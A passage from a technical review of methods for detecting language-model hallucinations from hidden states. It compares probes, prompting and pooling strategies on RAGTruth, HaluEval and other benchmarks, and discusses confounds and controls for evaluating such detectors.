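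An observer can also detect hallucinations in closed models' responses. With the largest observer, AUROC was 0.811 on GPT-4's responses and 0.824 on GPT-3.5's, compared with 0.842 to 0.916 for the four open models. The figure for GPT-4 is imprecise because only 42 of GPT-4's 450 test responses contain a hallucination. RAGTruth's responses all come from old models, so these results do not establish that the same holds for current ones.

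Changing the dataset did more damage than changing the generator. The researchers applied the same probes to HaluEval without any further training:

| HaluEval task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.837–0.943 |
| Dialogue | 0.682–0.804 |
| Summarization | 0.643–0.704 |

RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the drop on dialogue. But it does contain news summaries, so a lack of training examples for the task cannot explain the result on summarization. The probes' performance seems to depend less on who wrote a text than on what kinds of error a dataset contains and how they were labelled.

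### Asking the observer outright

If an observer's hidden states contain a judgement about the text, asking the observer directly might be the simplest way to obtain it. Rathmayr and colleagues asked each observer whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. The three Qwen models reached an AUROC of 0.661 to 0.728, and Llama 3.1 scored 0.418, which is worse than guessing. For every observer, the probe on the same model scored at least 0.166 higher.

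This comparison favours the probe. The researchers wrote one prompt and did not adjust it for any of the models, and they describe the results as a lower bound on what prompting could achieve. The probe could also learn what RAGTruth's annotators count as a hallucination from 15,090 labelled examples, while the prompted model had none. When Parchiev and colleagues trained a small model on labelled RAGTruth summaries, its direct judgements outperformed a probe on its hidden states. Part of the 0.166 gap may therefore come from training rather than hidden knowledge.

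There is a further reason why asking can understate what a model has worked out. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and the model answered "YES" to all 1,200. The researchers then looked at the margin behind each answer:

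m = score of "YES" − score of "NO"

The model outputs "YES" whenever m is above zero. Here m was always above zero, but it tended to be higher for valid conclusions. For example, if m is 5 for a valid conclusion and 2 for an invalid one, the model outputs "YES" both times, but a cut-off of 3 would separate them. Moving the cut-off alone raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

| AUROC on logical conclusions | Margin | Probe |
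|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage was 0.076 for the smallest model and about 0.01 for the others. Most of the apparent hidden knowledge was already in the scores the model uses to choose its answer.

A badly placed threshold can explain some of the poor prompted results on RAGTruth, but not all. The smallest Qwen2.5 observer almost never answered "Yes", and its F1 at the standard threshold was only 0.239. But AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the AUROC gap of 0.166 needs another explanation. Rathmayr and colleagues do not know why Llama's AUROC was only 0.418. One possibility is that the model reversed the meanings of the two answers. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter model had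 an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse.

Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, found a similar contrast on questions about financial reports. They ran GPT-4.1-mini's answers through the small Qwen3 model and trained a classifier on two internal measurements from ReDeEP, the source score and the stored-knowledge score. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.75, while Qwen3 reached 0.45 when asked directly. When asked directly, Qwen3 was right about 79% of the hallucinations it reported but caught only 31% of all hallucinations, so much of the difference could be because it flagged too few answers. The classifier also scored 0.75 on Qwen3's own answers, but F1 depends partly on how common errors are in each set, so the similar scores do not show that the two models' answers were equally easy to check.

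### How much hidden states add to visible information

Even a generator's own hidden states may be largely redundant if the output already gives its errors away. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this directly in October 2026. They first built the best detector they could without hidden states, S, then added the hidden states, H, and calculated

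gain = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S)

The first detector used five kinds of information: the answer itself, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and signals from generation. The generation signals included the model's token probabilities and how much its answers varied across repeated attempts. A separate classifier scored each kind of information, and another classifier combined the scores. Adding hidden states gave the combining classifier one more score.

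The researchers used two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended task, a model had to name the catalogue identifier for a described attack technique or software weakness, and an answer was wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The other task was multiple choice.

| AUROC | Output and prompt | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, Qwen2.5 | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.004 |
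| Open-ended, Llama 3.1 | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

On the open-ended task, a probe on the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.978 but added only 0.004 to what the other information already provided. The identifier alone gave 0.983 for Qwen2.5, which left hardly any room for improvement. The same identifiers could appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were fake. The hidden states added more with multiple-choice answers, which reveal less.

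A wrong number in a summary is probably closer to the multiple-choice case, since "11" looks no more suspicious than "nine". But neither task involved a source document, and the comparison didn't include a text-only detector that checks an answer against one. The first detector also used the generator's token probabilities, which outsiders often cannot get. The small gains show that a probe can score high and still add little, but they don't settle how much hidden states would add on summaries.

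In another example of visible errors, Villuri and colleagues had small models write conclusions instead of judging them. Ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than the hidden states did. Under strict labels, the AUROC for the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.947 with the simple features and 0.818 with the hidden states. The mistakes were easy to see because these models often failed by writing fragments, whereas a fluent summary with one wrong detail has no such visible sign of error.

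### Comparing the writer with other readers

Obeso and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, using long factual answers. They trained a detector on each of five models, using that model's own answers, and tested every detector on the answers of all five. Training also adjusted the underlying models slightly, so the detectors were not plain probes. A detector's AUROC on another model's answers was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers.

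Detectors built on larger models did better regardless of which model wrote the text, so a larger model's states were more useful for checking a small model's answers than the small model's own. Training adjusted more parameters in the larger models, which may explain some of their advantage. The labels concern facts about the world, and there was no source text to compare the answers against.

Facts about the world are also where private knowledge would matter most, because models differ in which facts they have stored. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested for such knowledge by training probes to predict whether a particular model would answer a question correctly. One probe used that model's own hidden states after it had processed the question, and the others used the hidden states of different models.

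Across all questions, a model's own states gave little or no consistent advantage over another model's states. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so signs that a question was hard for one model also helped predict the other's errors. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own states then had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on maths. This selection probably exaggerates the advantage, because any sign of whether the other model was right now predicts the opposite of the first model's result.

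Ashuach and colleagues think the difference reflects memory. Each model has its own store of facts, while a maths problem contains what is needed to solve it. Summaries are similar to maths problems because the source article contains everything needed to check them. That would suggest little advantage in using the writing model's own states, but the experiment included no source texts, and the probes were never given an answer.

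Published results on RAGTruth seem to favour observers. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* reports that a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's own states reached an AUROC of 0.80 on that model's responses overall and 0.64 on its summaries. Rathmayr and colleagues' largest observer reached 0.842 on Llama-2-7B's responses, and their observers reached 0.770 to 0.838 on summaries from all six generators. But these results don't isolate the effect of using another model's states. The observers were newer models, mostly as large as Llama-2-7B or larger, their probes were trained on responses from six generators instead of one, and the two studies used different training methods for their probes.

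None of these studies includes the experiment that would settle whether the writing model's own states are needed to detect hallucinations in summaries. It would run summaries written by an open model through both that model and an observer model of similar size, then train a probe on each model's states with the same labels, pooling and limits on fitting. Adding a larger observer would show whether a more capable reader can make up for lacking any information found only in the writer's states. Adding each probe's score to a good text-only detector would show whether the writer's states contribute anything that the observer's do not.

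RAGTruth already contains the responses of four open models, so much of this is possible without new annotation. Rathmayr and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a probe on the generators' own states. The main obstacle is that the test portion has only 150 summaries per generator, too few to measure a difference of 0.02 reliably. A tie would show that an observer does not need the writing model's private information, but the writing model's states might still contain some.

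## Whether the scores measure hallucination or features of the test data

Comparing a writing model's states with an observer's would reveal little if both probes succeeded by recognising how researchers had built the test set. In *PARALLAX* (May 2026), Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that this kind of recognition explains much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations. They ran 22 detection methods on six test sets, but only Llama-3.3-70B went through the full evaluation. On the other eleven open models, they ran three probes and one sampling method on two of the test sets.

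### A control that compares words

Four of the six test sets supply a correct and a wrong answer to each question. According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, both answers appear in the model's prompt, so a probe can pick up differences in wording instead of anything about the model's uncertainty. To measure how much the wording gives away, they built a control that uses no hidden states:

s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref))

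Here r_hal is the hallucinated answer and r_ref is the reference answer, which is listed as correct. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts, with less weight on words that are common throughout the collection. The cosine is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. If all words have equal weight, "six to nine hurricanes" and "six to 11 hurricanes" share three of their four words, so s is 0.75, while the correct answer compared with itself would score 1.

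The researchers' own probe, DRIFT, averages the hidden states over the response at four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way through the model, and compares each pair of layers a and b:

φ = [h(b) − h(a), cos(h(a), h(b)), ‖h(b) − h(a)‖]

Each hidden state in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, so the six pairs give 6 × 8,194 = 49,164 inputs to a logistic regression. The table compares DRIFT with the word control, with SAPLMA and with three methods that need no labelled hallucinations (INSIDE, MIND and HaloScope).

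| AUROC, Llama-3.3-70B | Word control | DRIFT | SAPLMA | Label-free methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.48–0.50 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.48–0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.51–0.59 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48–0.55 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.50–0.67 |
| RAGTruth | not run | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50–0.51 |

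On HaluEval, the control, which uses no signals from inside the model, does slightly better than DRIFT. When Llama wrote its own answers to the questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Other near-perfect results therefore need a check of this kind, including those of Aiersilan, whose probes all reached at least 0.997 on HaluEval's questions. The label-free methods score close to 0.5 almost everywhere, so they mostly fail even where the wording might have helped them.

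The fall to 0.62 is the study's best evidence, but it does not isolate the effect of wording, because the errors in the second run also differed in source and needed new labels. They were Llama's own errors, which may be harder to detect than supplied ones. In work by Lee and colleagues, a direction found using supplied answers failed completely on a model's own answers.

The control also has an unfair advantage because it uses the reference answer. If the correct answer under test is the reference itself, almost any wrong answer will score lower, however subtle the error. A high score for the control shows that a probe could use the same shortcut only if the probe also has access to the reference. It would have that access if both answers were in the prompt, but Lee and colleagues computed hidden states for each answer separately. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers but not the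 correct ones, so the risk in their design is that a probe could detect ChatGPT's style.

Some of the numbers in *PARALLAX* are hard to reconcile. SAPLMA scores 0.54 on HaluEval, where the wording supposedly reveals which answers are hallucinated, although Aiersilan's similar probes were almost perfect on the same kind of data. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report that the control explains 81% of the variance in scores on the four sets with supplied answers. That figure cannot hold for all their methods, because the control has one value per test set and the methods range from 0.43 to 1.00 on HaluEval alone.

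Their HaluEval sample contains only questions, so the finding does not directly cover summaries or dialogue. The same procedure produced the errors in HaluEval's summaries and dialogue, and Li, Cheng and colleagues, who built HaluEval, acknowledge that the quality of these errors depends on how well ChatGPT followed complex instructions. But nobody has run the word control on the summaries or dialogue.

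Giving DRIFT the differences between layers as well as the hidden states did not improve its average score on HaluBench or TruthfulQA. With only the hidden states, it averages 0.883 on HaluBench across the twelve models, compared with 0.879 for the full version. On TruthfulQA it averages 0.718, compared with 0.669.

DRIFT also transferred poorly. The researchers trained it on one set and tested it on another in 30 combinations, 26 of which gave an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.61. The highest was 0.725, when they trained it on HaluEval and tested it on HaluBench. Hussain and Kantarcioglu present this as transfer between test sets of the same kind, but their table lists HaluEval's answers as supplied and HaluBench's as freshly generated.

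### Length and word-overlap labels

Even when models write their own answers instead of being given them, features such as length can still help identify the wrong ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines answers that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B wrote to three sets of questions. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and length alone detected them with an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. Eigenscore, the hidden-state measure behind INSIDE, reached 0.75 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral, and its correlation with length was 0.83 and 0.89.

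Labels can also inflate a detector's score. Many studies label an answer by its ROUGE-L score, which depends on the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with the reference. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", they share only one word, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.29. At the usual cut-off of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination. Because such labels penalise long answers, detectors that respond to length can appear to work. On one question set, perplexity (a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words) scored 0.852 for Mistral with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed much better with human judgement.

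These results concern short answers, and length seems to matter much less for summaries. Rathmayr and colleagues found that ranking by length gave an AUROC of 0.515 on RAGTruth's summaries, compared with 0.712 on its answers to questions.

### A rule that recognises only the task

In RAGTruth, a stronger clue is the kind of task. Models make far more errors in business descriptions than in summaries or answers. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* tests a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. For a yes-or-no rule like this,

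AUROC = (1 + share of hallucinated responses flagged − share of faithful responses flagged) / 2

Of Llama-2-7B's 450 test responses, 226 contain a hallucination and 224 are faithful. Business descriptions make up 123 of the hallucinated responses but only 27 of the faithful ones. A rule that flags every business description therefore flags 54% of the hallucinated responses and 12% of the faithful ones, for an AUROC of 0.71. The token version of ReDeEP, one of the leading methods on RAGTruth, scores 0.73.

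| AUROC by generator, all tasks | Task rule | ReDeEP, token version | Largest observer probe of Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.762 | – | 0.824 |
| GPT-4 | 0.776 | – | 0.811 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.727 | – | 0.886 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.842 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.809 | 0.818 | 0.916 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.759 | – | 0.865 |

A probe could easily learn this rule, because the prompts for business descriptions contain data in JSON, a structured text format. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer identified these prompts with an AUROC of 1.0. ReDeEP's advantage largely disappears within individual tasks. Its score on Llama-2-7B's business descriptions is 0.395, which is worse than guessing, and a simple linear probe beats it on all three tasks.

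The same doubt applies to *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which re-expresses hidden states as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It reports scores above 0.80 on RAGTruth for both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, but the task rule alone reaches 0.81 for the larger model.

The out-of-distribution study also found almost no transfer. Linear probes trained on one RAGTruth task scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on another, and those trained on all of RAGTruth scored 0.51 on answers to SQuAD questions. ReDeEP needs no training in the usual sense, but it has settings to tune. With Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.62 on the Dolly dataset when tuned on Dolly and 0.50 when tuned on RAGTruth. CH-Wang and colleagues likewise found that probes transferred poorly between tasks and from manufactured errors to real ones.

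The linear probes may have failed less completely than their reported AUROC suggests. In the study's tables, their AUROC is nearly always the same as their recall. This would happen if the researchers calculated AUROC from yes-or-no decisions and averaged recall over the two classes. A probe that flags every text in a new collection would then have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even if it gives higher scores to the hallucinated texts. Some of the apparent failure could therefore come from a badly placed threshold. This explanation does not apply to ReDeEP, whose AUROC does not match its recall in this way.

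### 0.47 or 0.88 on the same collection

The results conflict most on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state in *PARALLAX* that all their methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, whereas the observer probes of Rathmayr and colleagues scored 0.879 to 0.894. Two results in *PARALLAX* also fall outside the stated range of 0.43 to 0.57. A method called PRISM scored 0.39, and a probe that measures how much hidden states vary across ten new responses scored 0.78.

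| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu (DRIFT) | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth responses | 500 in all, 80% for training | 15,090 for training, 2,700 for testing |
| Probed model | Llama-3.3-70B, 4-bit precision | four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 16-bit |
| Pooling | mean over the response | mean over the response |
| Layers | four, at 60–85% of depth | one, just past the middle |
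| Numbers per response | 49,164 | 2,048 to 5,120, reduced to 512 |

An 80/20 split leaves only 100 responses for testing, so a detector that guesses at random would score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of samples. The differences between most of the methods are therefore meaningless, and even PRISM's 0.39 could be due to chance. But chance cannot explain the 0.78, and a probe whose true score was 0.88 would almost never score 0.47.

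**Training data and capacity.** The papers give some support to this explanation. DRIFT has about 123 inputs for each training response, and a linear classifier with more inputs than examples can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones. Even with 15,090 training responses and no limit on the probe, Rathmayr and colleagues' largest observer reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training data but only 0.801 on the test data. *PARALLAX*'s scores on RAGTruth were also still unstable with all 400 training examples.

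A shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation, because DRIFT reached 0.91 on HaluBench with equally few examples. The errors in RAGTruth may be harder to learn from so little data, but nobody has tested this by training the observer probe on 400 responses.

Differences in pooling, layer choice and numerical precision seem too small to explain the low scores. For the observer probes, averaging over the response mattered more than the choice of layer. The lack of averaging could account for part of SAPLMA's low score, since *PARALLAX* runs SAPLMA on the last token, but DRIFT already averages over the response and does not use the last layers. Aiersilan's probes also worked well on models stored at reduced precision.

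The labels may describe different responses from the ones the methods were tested on. This is conjecture, but it would explain why so many unrelated methods failed together. RAGTruth's annotators labelled responses from six older models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as a collection in which the model responds freely, and they do not say clearly whose responses Llama-3.3-70B processed. The mismatch would arise if Llama wrote new responses and the researchers kept the old labels. The probe's score of 0.78 would fit this account, because that probe uses ten new responses to the prompt and not the annotated one, so it could learn which prompts tend to cause errors.

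A weakness of the conjecture, however, is that a probe should be able to recognise the business descriptions and beat chance even with labels from other texts. *PARALLAX* describes its RAGTruth sample as news and questions, so the sample may not include business descriptions.

Studies whose labels clearly match the text get much better results. Li, Fang and colleagues labelled newly written responses to RAGTruth prompts. In their retest, SAPLMA scored 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.46 in *PARALLAX*, and MIND scored 0.63 to 0.84, compared with 0.51. HaloScope remained weak at 0.57 to 0.61. Parchiev and colleagues used RAGTruth's original responses and labels and kept the tasks separate. Their probes scored 0.87 to 0.88 on answers to questions, about 0.85 on business descriptions and 0.77 to 0.83 on summaries.

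RAGTruth is therefore not too hard for hidden-state probes in general. Running DRIFT and the observer probe on the same 400 original responses would show whether too little data or the labels caused the low scores. If the observer probe also scored at chance, the cause would be the shortage of data. If both probes did well, the likely cause would be the labels or another fault in the original run.

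### How far the defence goes

Rathmayr and colleagues tested several alternative explanations for their results. When they compared only responses of similar length, the largest observer's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. When they scored the three tasks separately and averaged the results, it was 0.859. Leaving a generator out of the training data made little difference. The probe beat the task rule for all six generators in the table above, by 0.035 to 0.16.

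They also argue that a probe needs training data that matches its intended use. For three of the four observers, they trained another set of probes on 428,619 answers to questions, with no source text and with labels based on word overlap. These probes, and one trained on 100,000 such answers for the fourth observer, scored 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, far below those trained on 15,090 matching responses. Other settings also differed, but the gap was still 0.080 to 0.208 after accounting for the largest difference. Poor transfer can result from unsuitable training labels, so it does not prove that the hidden states lack a usable signal.

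However, none of these controls keeps the observers from relying on which model wrote a summary. Mistral-7B made errors in 65% of its RAGTruth summaries and GPT-3.5 in 6%. Ranking summaries only by their model's average error rate gives an AUROC of 0.78 over the whole collection. The observers score 0.770 to 0.838 on the test summaries, which come from the same six models.

No experiment shows that the probes use the generator's writing style, but the published results cannot rule it out. Rathmayr and colleagues report results for each generator with all tasks combined, and for each task with all generators combined. Parchiev and colleagues' results for summaries also combine the generators.

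Tests on summaries by a single model avoid both clues, and their results are less impressive. The linear probe in the out-of-distribution study scored 0.64 on Llama-2-7B's summaries, though that figure may understate how well the probe ranks them. On XSum, Li, Fang and colleagues' best result with any of their four models was 0.70, from a method that writes several summaries and checks whether they contradict one another. The best method using hidden states reached 0.68. The result for CH-Wang and colleagues' older probe is more encouraging, since it clearly beat random guessing at a tuned rate on one model's news summaries.

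### Controls for a credible result on summaries

None of the summarization studies described so far applies all of these controls:

- Label the exact text that the probed model processes. Labels from another model's summary of the same article say little about this one, and using them could make a good detector look useless.
- Report AUROC for one task and one generator at a time. Otherwise a detector can do well by recognising business data or Mistral's style.
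- Put all summaries of the same article in either the training data or the test data. RAGTruth has six responses to each prompt, so a random split lets a probe learn which articles cause errors.
- Compare the probe with summary length, the share of words missing from the article, and a good text-only detector. None of these should have access to a reference summary, since a detector in use would not have one.
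- Have people check a sample of the labels. Word overlap can mark a correct text as wrong, and a probe trained on an automatic judge's labels may learn the judge's habits.
- Limit the probe's capacity using only the training data, and report results for several training sizes. This would show whether a low score means that the signal is absent or that the probe memorised its examples.
- Test on a second collection of organic errors without adjusting anything, and calculate AUROC from the scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. A result within one collection may depend on its annotators' conventions, and a poor threshold can hide a ranking that still works.
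- Give confidence intervals. For Llama-2-7B's 150 test summaries in RAGTruth, of which 51 contain errors, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of about 0.08 either way, which is larger than many of the differences between published methods.

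## Why small local errors are harder to detect

A reply that a model has invented from beginning to end gives a detector dozens of wrong tokens to find, while the hurricane summary gives it one. Jeong and colleagues think this helps explain why their flow signatures worked worse on summaries and dialogue than on short answers. They proposed this after seeing the results, however, and did not measure how large the errors were. At least four explanations would fit:

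- The wrong token leaves a clear sign, but the detector averages it with the signs from all the correct tokens.
- A small error barely changes the hidden states, so there is little to find even at the wrong token.
- Annotators and automatic judges disagree about small errors, so the labels are unreliable.
- Summarization and dialogue are hard for the model that writes the text, so its internal signals are less clear-cut.

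Jeong and colleagues raise all of these except averaging.

### Local in the text and local in depth

An error can be local in the text, with only a few wrong tokens, even when the movement of the hidden state is not local in depth, meaning confined to a few layers. The "11" is a single token, but the hidden state may have moved toward it gradually over twenty layers.

Jeong and colleagues describe the errors in summaries as small and local in the text, and the movement behind the errors they miss as spread over many layers. But to explain why clamping a single layer helps summaries so little, they say the deviations in long texts are spread over tokens as well as layers. This is hard to reconcile with small local errors unless one wrong token disturbs the states of many later tokens, which they did not test.

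### How averaging hides a small error

Suppose a probe gives every token a score. Correct tokens score 0 on average and wrong tokens score d. If k of the n tokens in a response are wrong, the average score of the response moves by

shift = k·d / n

With a linear probe, it makes no difference whether the detector averages the hidden states or the token scores, because

w·h̄ + b = (1/n) Σ (w·hᵢ + b)

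How visible the shift is depends on the noise. Some noise differs from token to token, and averaging reduces it. Other noise moves all the tokens of a response together, for example because of its topic or style, and averaging does nothing about that. If the token noise has a standard deviation of 1, the response-level noise has a standard deviation of s, and both follow bell curves, then

AUROC = Φ( (k·d/n) / √(2(1/n + s²)) )

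Here is an illustration with made-up values: a response of 100 tokens, d = 2 and s = 0.2.

| Wrong tokens out of 100 | Shift in the average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 1.00 | over 0.99 |

Each wrong token is equally suspicious in every row, but the detector goes from nearly useless to nearly perfect.

The obvious alternative is to use the highest token score instead of the average. The next table compares the two, again with made-up values.

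| 100-token responses | AUROC, average | AUROC, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens shifted by 2, no response-level noise | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 3 tokens shifted by 2, response-level noise of 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| All 100 tokens shifted by 0.2, no response-level noise | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Taking the maximum over tokens works better when a few tokens are clearly wrong, and much worse when a weak sign is spread over the whole text. The same reasoning applies to layers. If an error affects only a few tokens but its movement is spread across many layers, a detector should look for a peak among the tokens and add up the evidence across the layers. Taking the maximum over both, as the flow-signature validator can, suits only errors concentrated in a few tokens and a few layers.

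The maximum also produces more false alarms on long texts, because every additional token is another chance of a high score by accident. If a correct token has a probability q of exceeding the threshold, and tokens are independent, a faithful response of n tokens triggers a false alarm with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With a threshold of 3 in the example above, q is 0.00135, and the false-alarm rate is about 3% for 20 tokens, 13% for 100 and 63% for 740. Neighbouring tokens in real text tend to have similar scores, so the rate would grow more slowly with length, but a fixed threshold would still cause more false alarms in long texts.

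This may have contributed to the flow-signature validator's many false alarms on summaries. It cannot explain the near-chance results on dialogue, where replies are usually shorter. Averaging over tokens cannot explain those results either, because the validator does not do it.

### Tests of the maximum against the average

Rathmayr and colleagues found that averaging worked better than using one late token, but they did not test the maximum. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, made the comparison directly. Their detector first turns each hidden state into 256 learned features, then takes the maximum of each feature over the response:

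uᵢ = ReLU(Wᵀhᵢ)

vⱼ = maxᵢ uᵢⱼ

score = w·v

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the detector takes each feature's maximum separately, it can combine evidence from different tokens. In the hurricane summary, one feature might be highest at "six" and another at "11".

The researchers compared a detector that takes the maximum with one that averages the same kind of features. They used three models and four sets of questions, with answers averaging 6 to 35 tokens. The maximum was better in all twelve combinations, raising AUROC by an average of 0.015 to 0.021, depending on the model.

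The learned features were essential. Taking the maximum of the raw hidden states did worse than taking the average in nine of the twelve combinations. A single number in a hidden state may be high for many reasons unrelated to errors, so its maximum is not a useful sign until training has combined it with other numbers.

Fujikawa and Sato also prove a result about how the two detectors learn. The gradient of the score determines how strongly one training example changes the detector. In a simplified case, every feature is active on a share α of the tokens, and the token where a feature peaks has the longest hidden state among the tokens where it is active. Then

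‖gradient with maximum‖² / ‖gradient with average‖² ≥ 1/α²

If features are active on a tenth of the tokens, the ratio is at least 100, so rare evidence affects training much more strongly. But the theorem compares the two detectors on one response with identical weights, so it does not guarantee that the detector using the maximum will be more accurate after training.

The maximum's advantage over the average is not consistently larger on long answers than on short ones, as it should be if averaging were the main problem. The researchers tested this on LongFact++, a set of long factual answers that Obeso and colleagues collected, with a median length of about 740 tokens. On answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the maximum reached an AUROC of 0.783 and the average 0.759. On answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama, both reached 0.739.

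This is a weak test for small errors, though, because an answer counted as hallucinated only if at least 10% of its checked names, dates and other details were unsupported. An answer with one wrong date among thirty such details would count as faithful.

Another comparison on the same kind of data suggests that detectors lose much of the signal when they combine tokens. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe on the 70-billion-parameter model, which judged details one at a time, reached 0.87, while the best score for whole answers by that model was 0.739. Part of the difference comes from the 10% rule, since answers with 9% and 11% unsupported details look almost the same but have opposite labels. Still, the 0.87 suggests that local errors leave a detectable trace in the hidden states, at least when they concern facts about the world.

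### Selecting the most suspicious tokens

A detector can average only the highest-scoring tokens, as a compromise between averaging all the token scores and taking the maximum. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025) do this in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*. They train their detector, HaMI, with multiple-instance learning, which uses labels for groups of items instead of individual ones. Each response is a group of tokens, labeled by whether it contains a hallucination, and HaMI has to learn which tokens should score high.

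For a response of n tokens, HaMI averages the k highest scores, where

k = ⌊0.1·n⌋ + 1

Let S⁺ be this average for a hallucinated response and S⁻ the average for a faithful one. Training minimises

loss = 1 − S⁺ + S⁻

If the two averages are 0.9 and 0.3, the loss is 0.4. Training can reduce it by raising scores in the hallucinated response or by lowering the highest scores in the faithful one. The second change is useful because it teaches the detector to ignore correct tokens that look suspicious.

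On two question sets and two models, HaMI's AUROC was 0.007 to 0.030 higher than that of a version that always used the last token. The answers averaged 10 to 17.5 tokens, so k was usually 2. In a 100-token summary it would be 11, and a single wrong number would still share the average with ten correct tokens. HaMI also adds a penalty for differences between neighbouring scores,

(score of token i − score of token i−1)²

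which discourages the isolated spike that one wrong number ought to produce. That may suit answers whose errors cover several tokens better than it suits the "11".

Niu, Haddadi and Pang did not compare HaMI with averaging over all tokens, but Fujikawa and Sato did, using the version of HaMI that relies only on hidden states. Averaging learned features beat HaMI in eleven of twelve combinations on short answers and on both sets of long answers, where it scored 0.759 against 0.711 and 0.739 against 0.665. The two detectors differ in more than how they combine tokens, but selecting suspicious tokens does not guarantee an improvement.

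Quantiles are another compromise. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) summarises each number in the hidden states by its maximum over the tokens, its 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same percentiles of its change from one layer to the next. It then compresses these summaries and trains a classifier on them. A percentile is less sensitive than a maximum to a single extreme value, and it does not keep rising as the text gets longer. But about five tokens in a 100-token response lie above the 95th percentile, so an error of one to three tokens can barely change it.

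On short answers of at most 64 tokens, the choice made little difference. Compared with the full method, using only the maximum changed the AUROC by −0.008 to +0.004, and using only the percentiles changed it by −0.008 to +0.007. The published comparison of summaries does not include a plain average.

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect for probes tested on answers to questions about a supplied passage. A probe that averaged the hidden states over all tokens and layers had an AUROC of 0.744, while a small transformer that processed tokens and layers separately reached 0.858. A probe that averaged over tokens but kept the layers separate scored 0.807, so more than half of the gain did not require separating the tokens. The transformer was also a more powerful classifier,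 which could account for part of the rest.

A detector that learns from token labels avoids the problem of combining tokens during training, but faces a different imbalance. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that hallucinated tokens were so rare in their data of mathematical solutions that training pushed the detector towards low scores everywhere. To compensate, they give wrong tokens more weight in training. If 3 of 100 tokens are wrong, each wrong token gets a weight of 0.97 and each correct one 0.03, so both groups have the same total weight of 2.91. The detector still needs a rule for turning token scores into a verdict on the whole text.

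### The sign is strongest where the error begins

In real text, the first wrong token appears to stand out much more than those after it, unlike in the illustration, where every wrong token was equally suspicious. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) recomputed the token probabilities for the RAGTruth responses of four open models and tested how well simple measures separated hallucinated tokens from the rest, depending on the token's place in the marked span.

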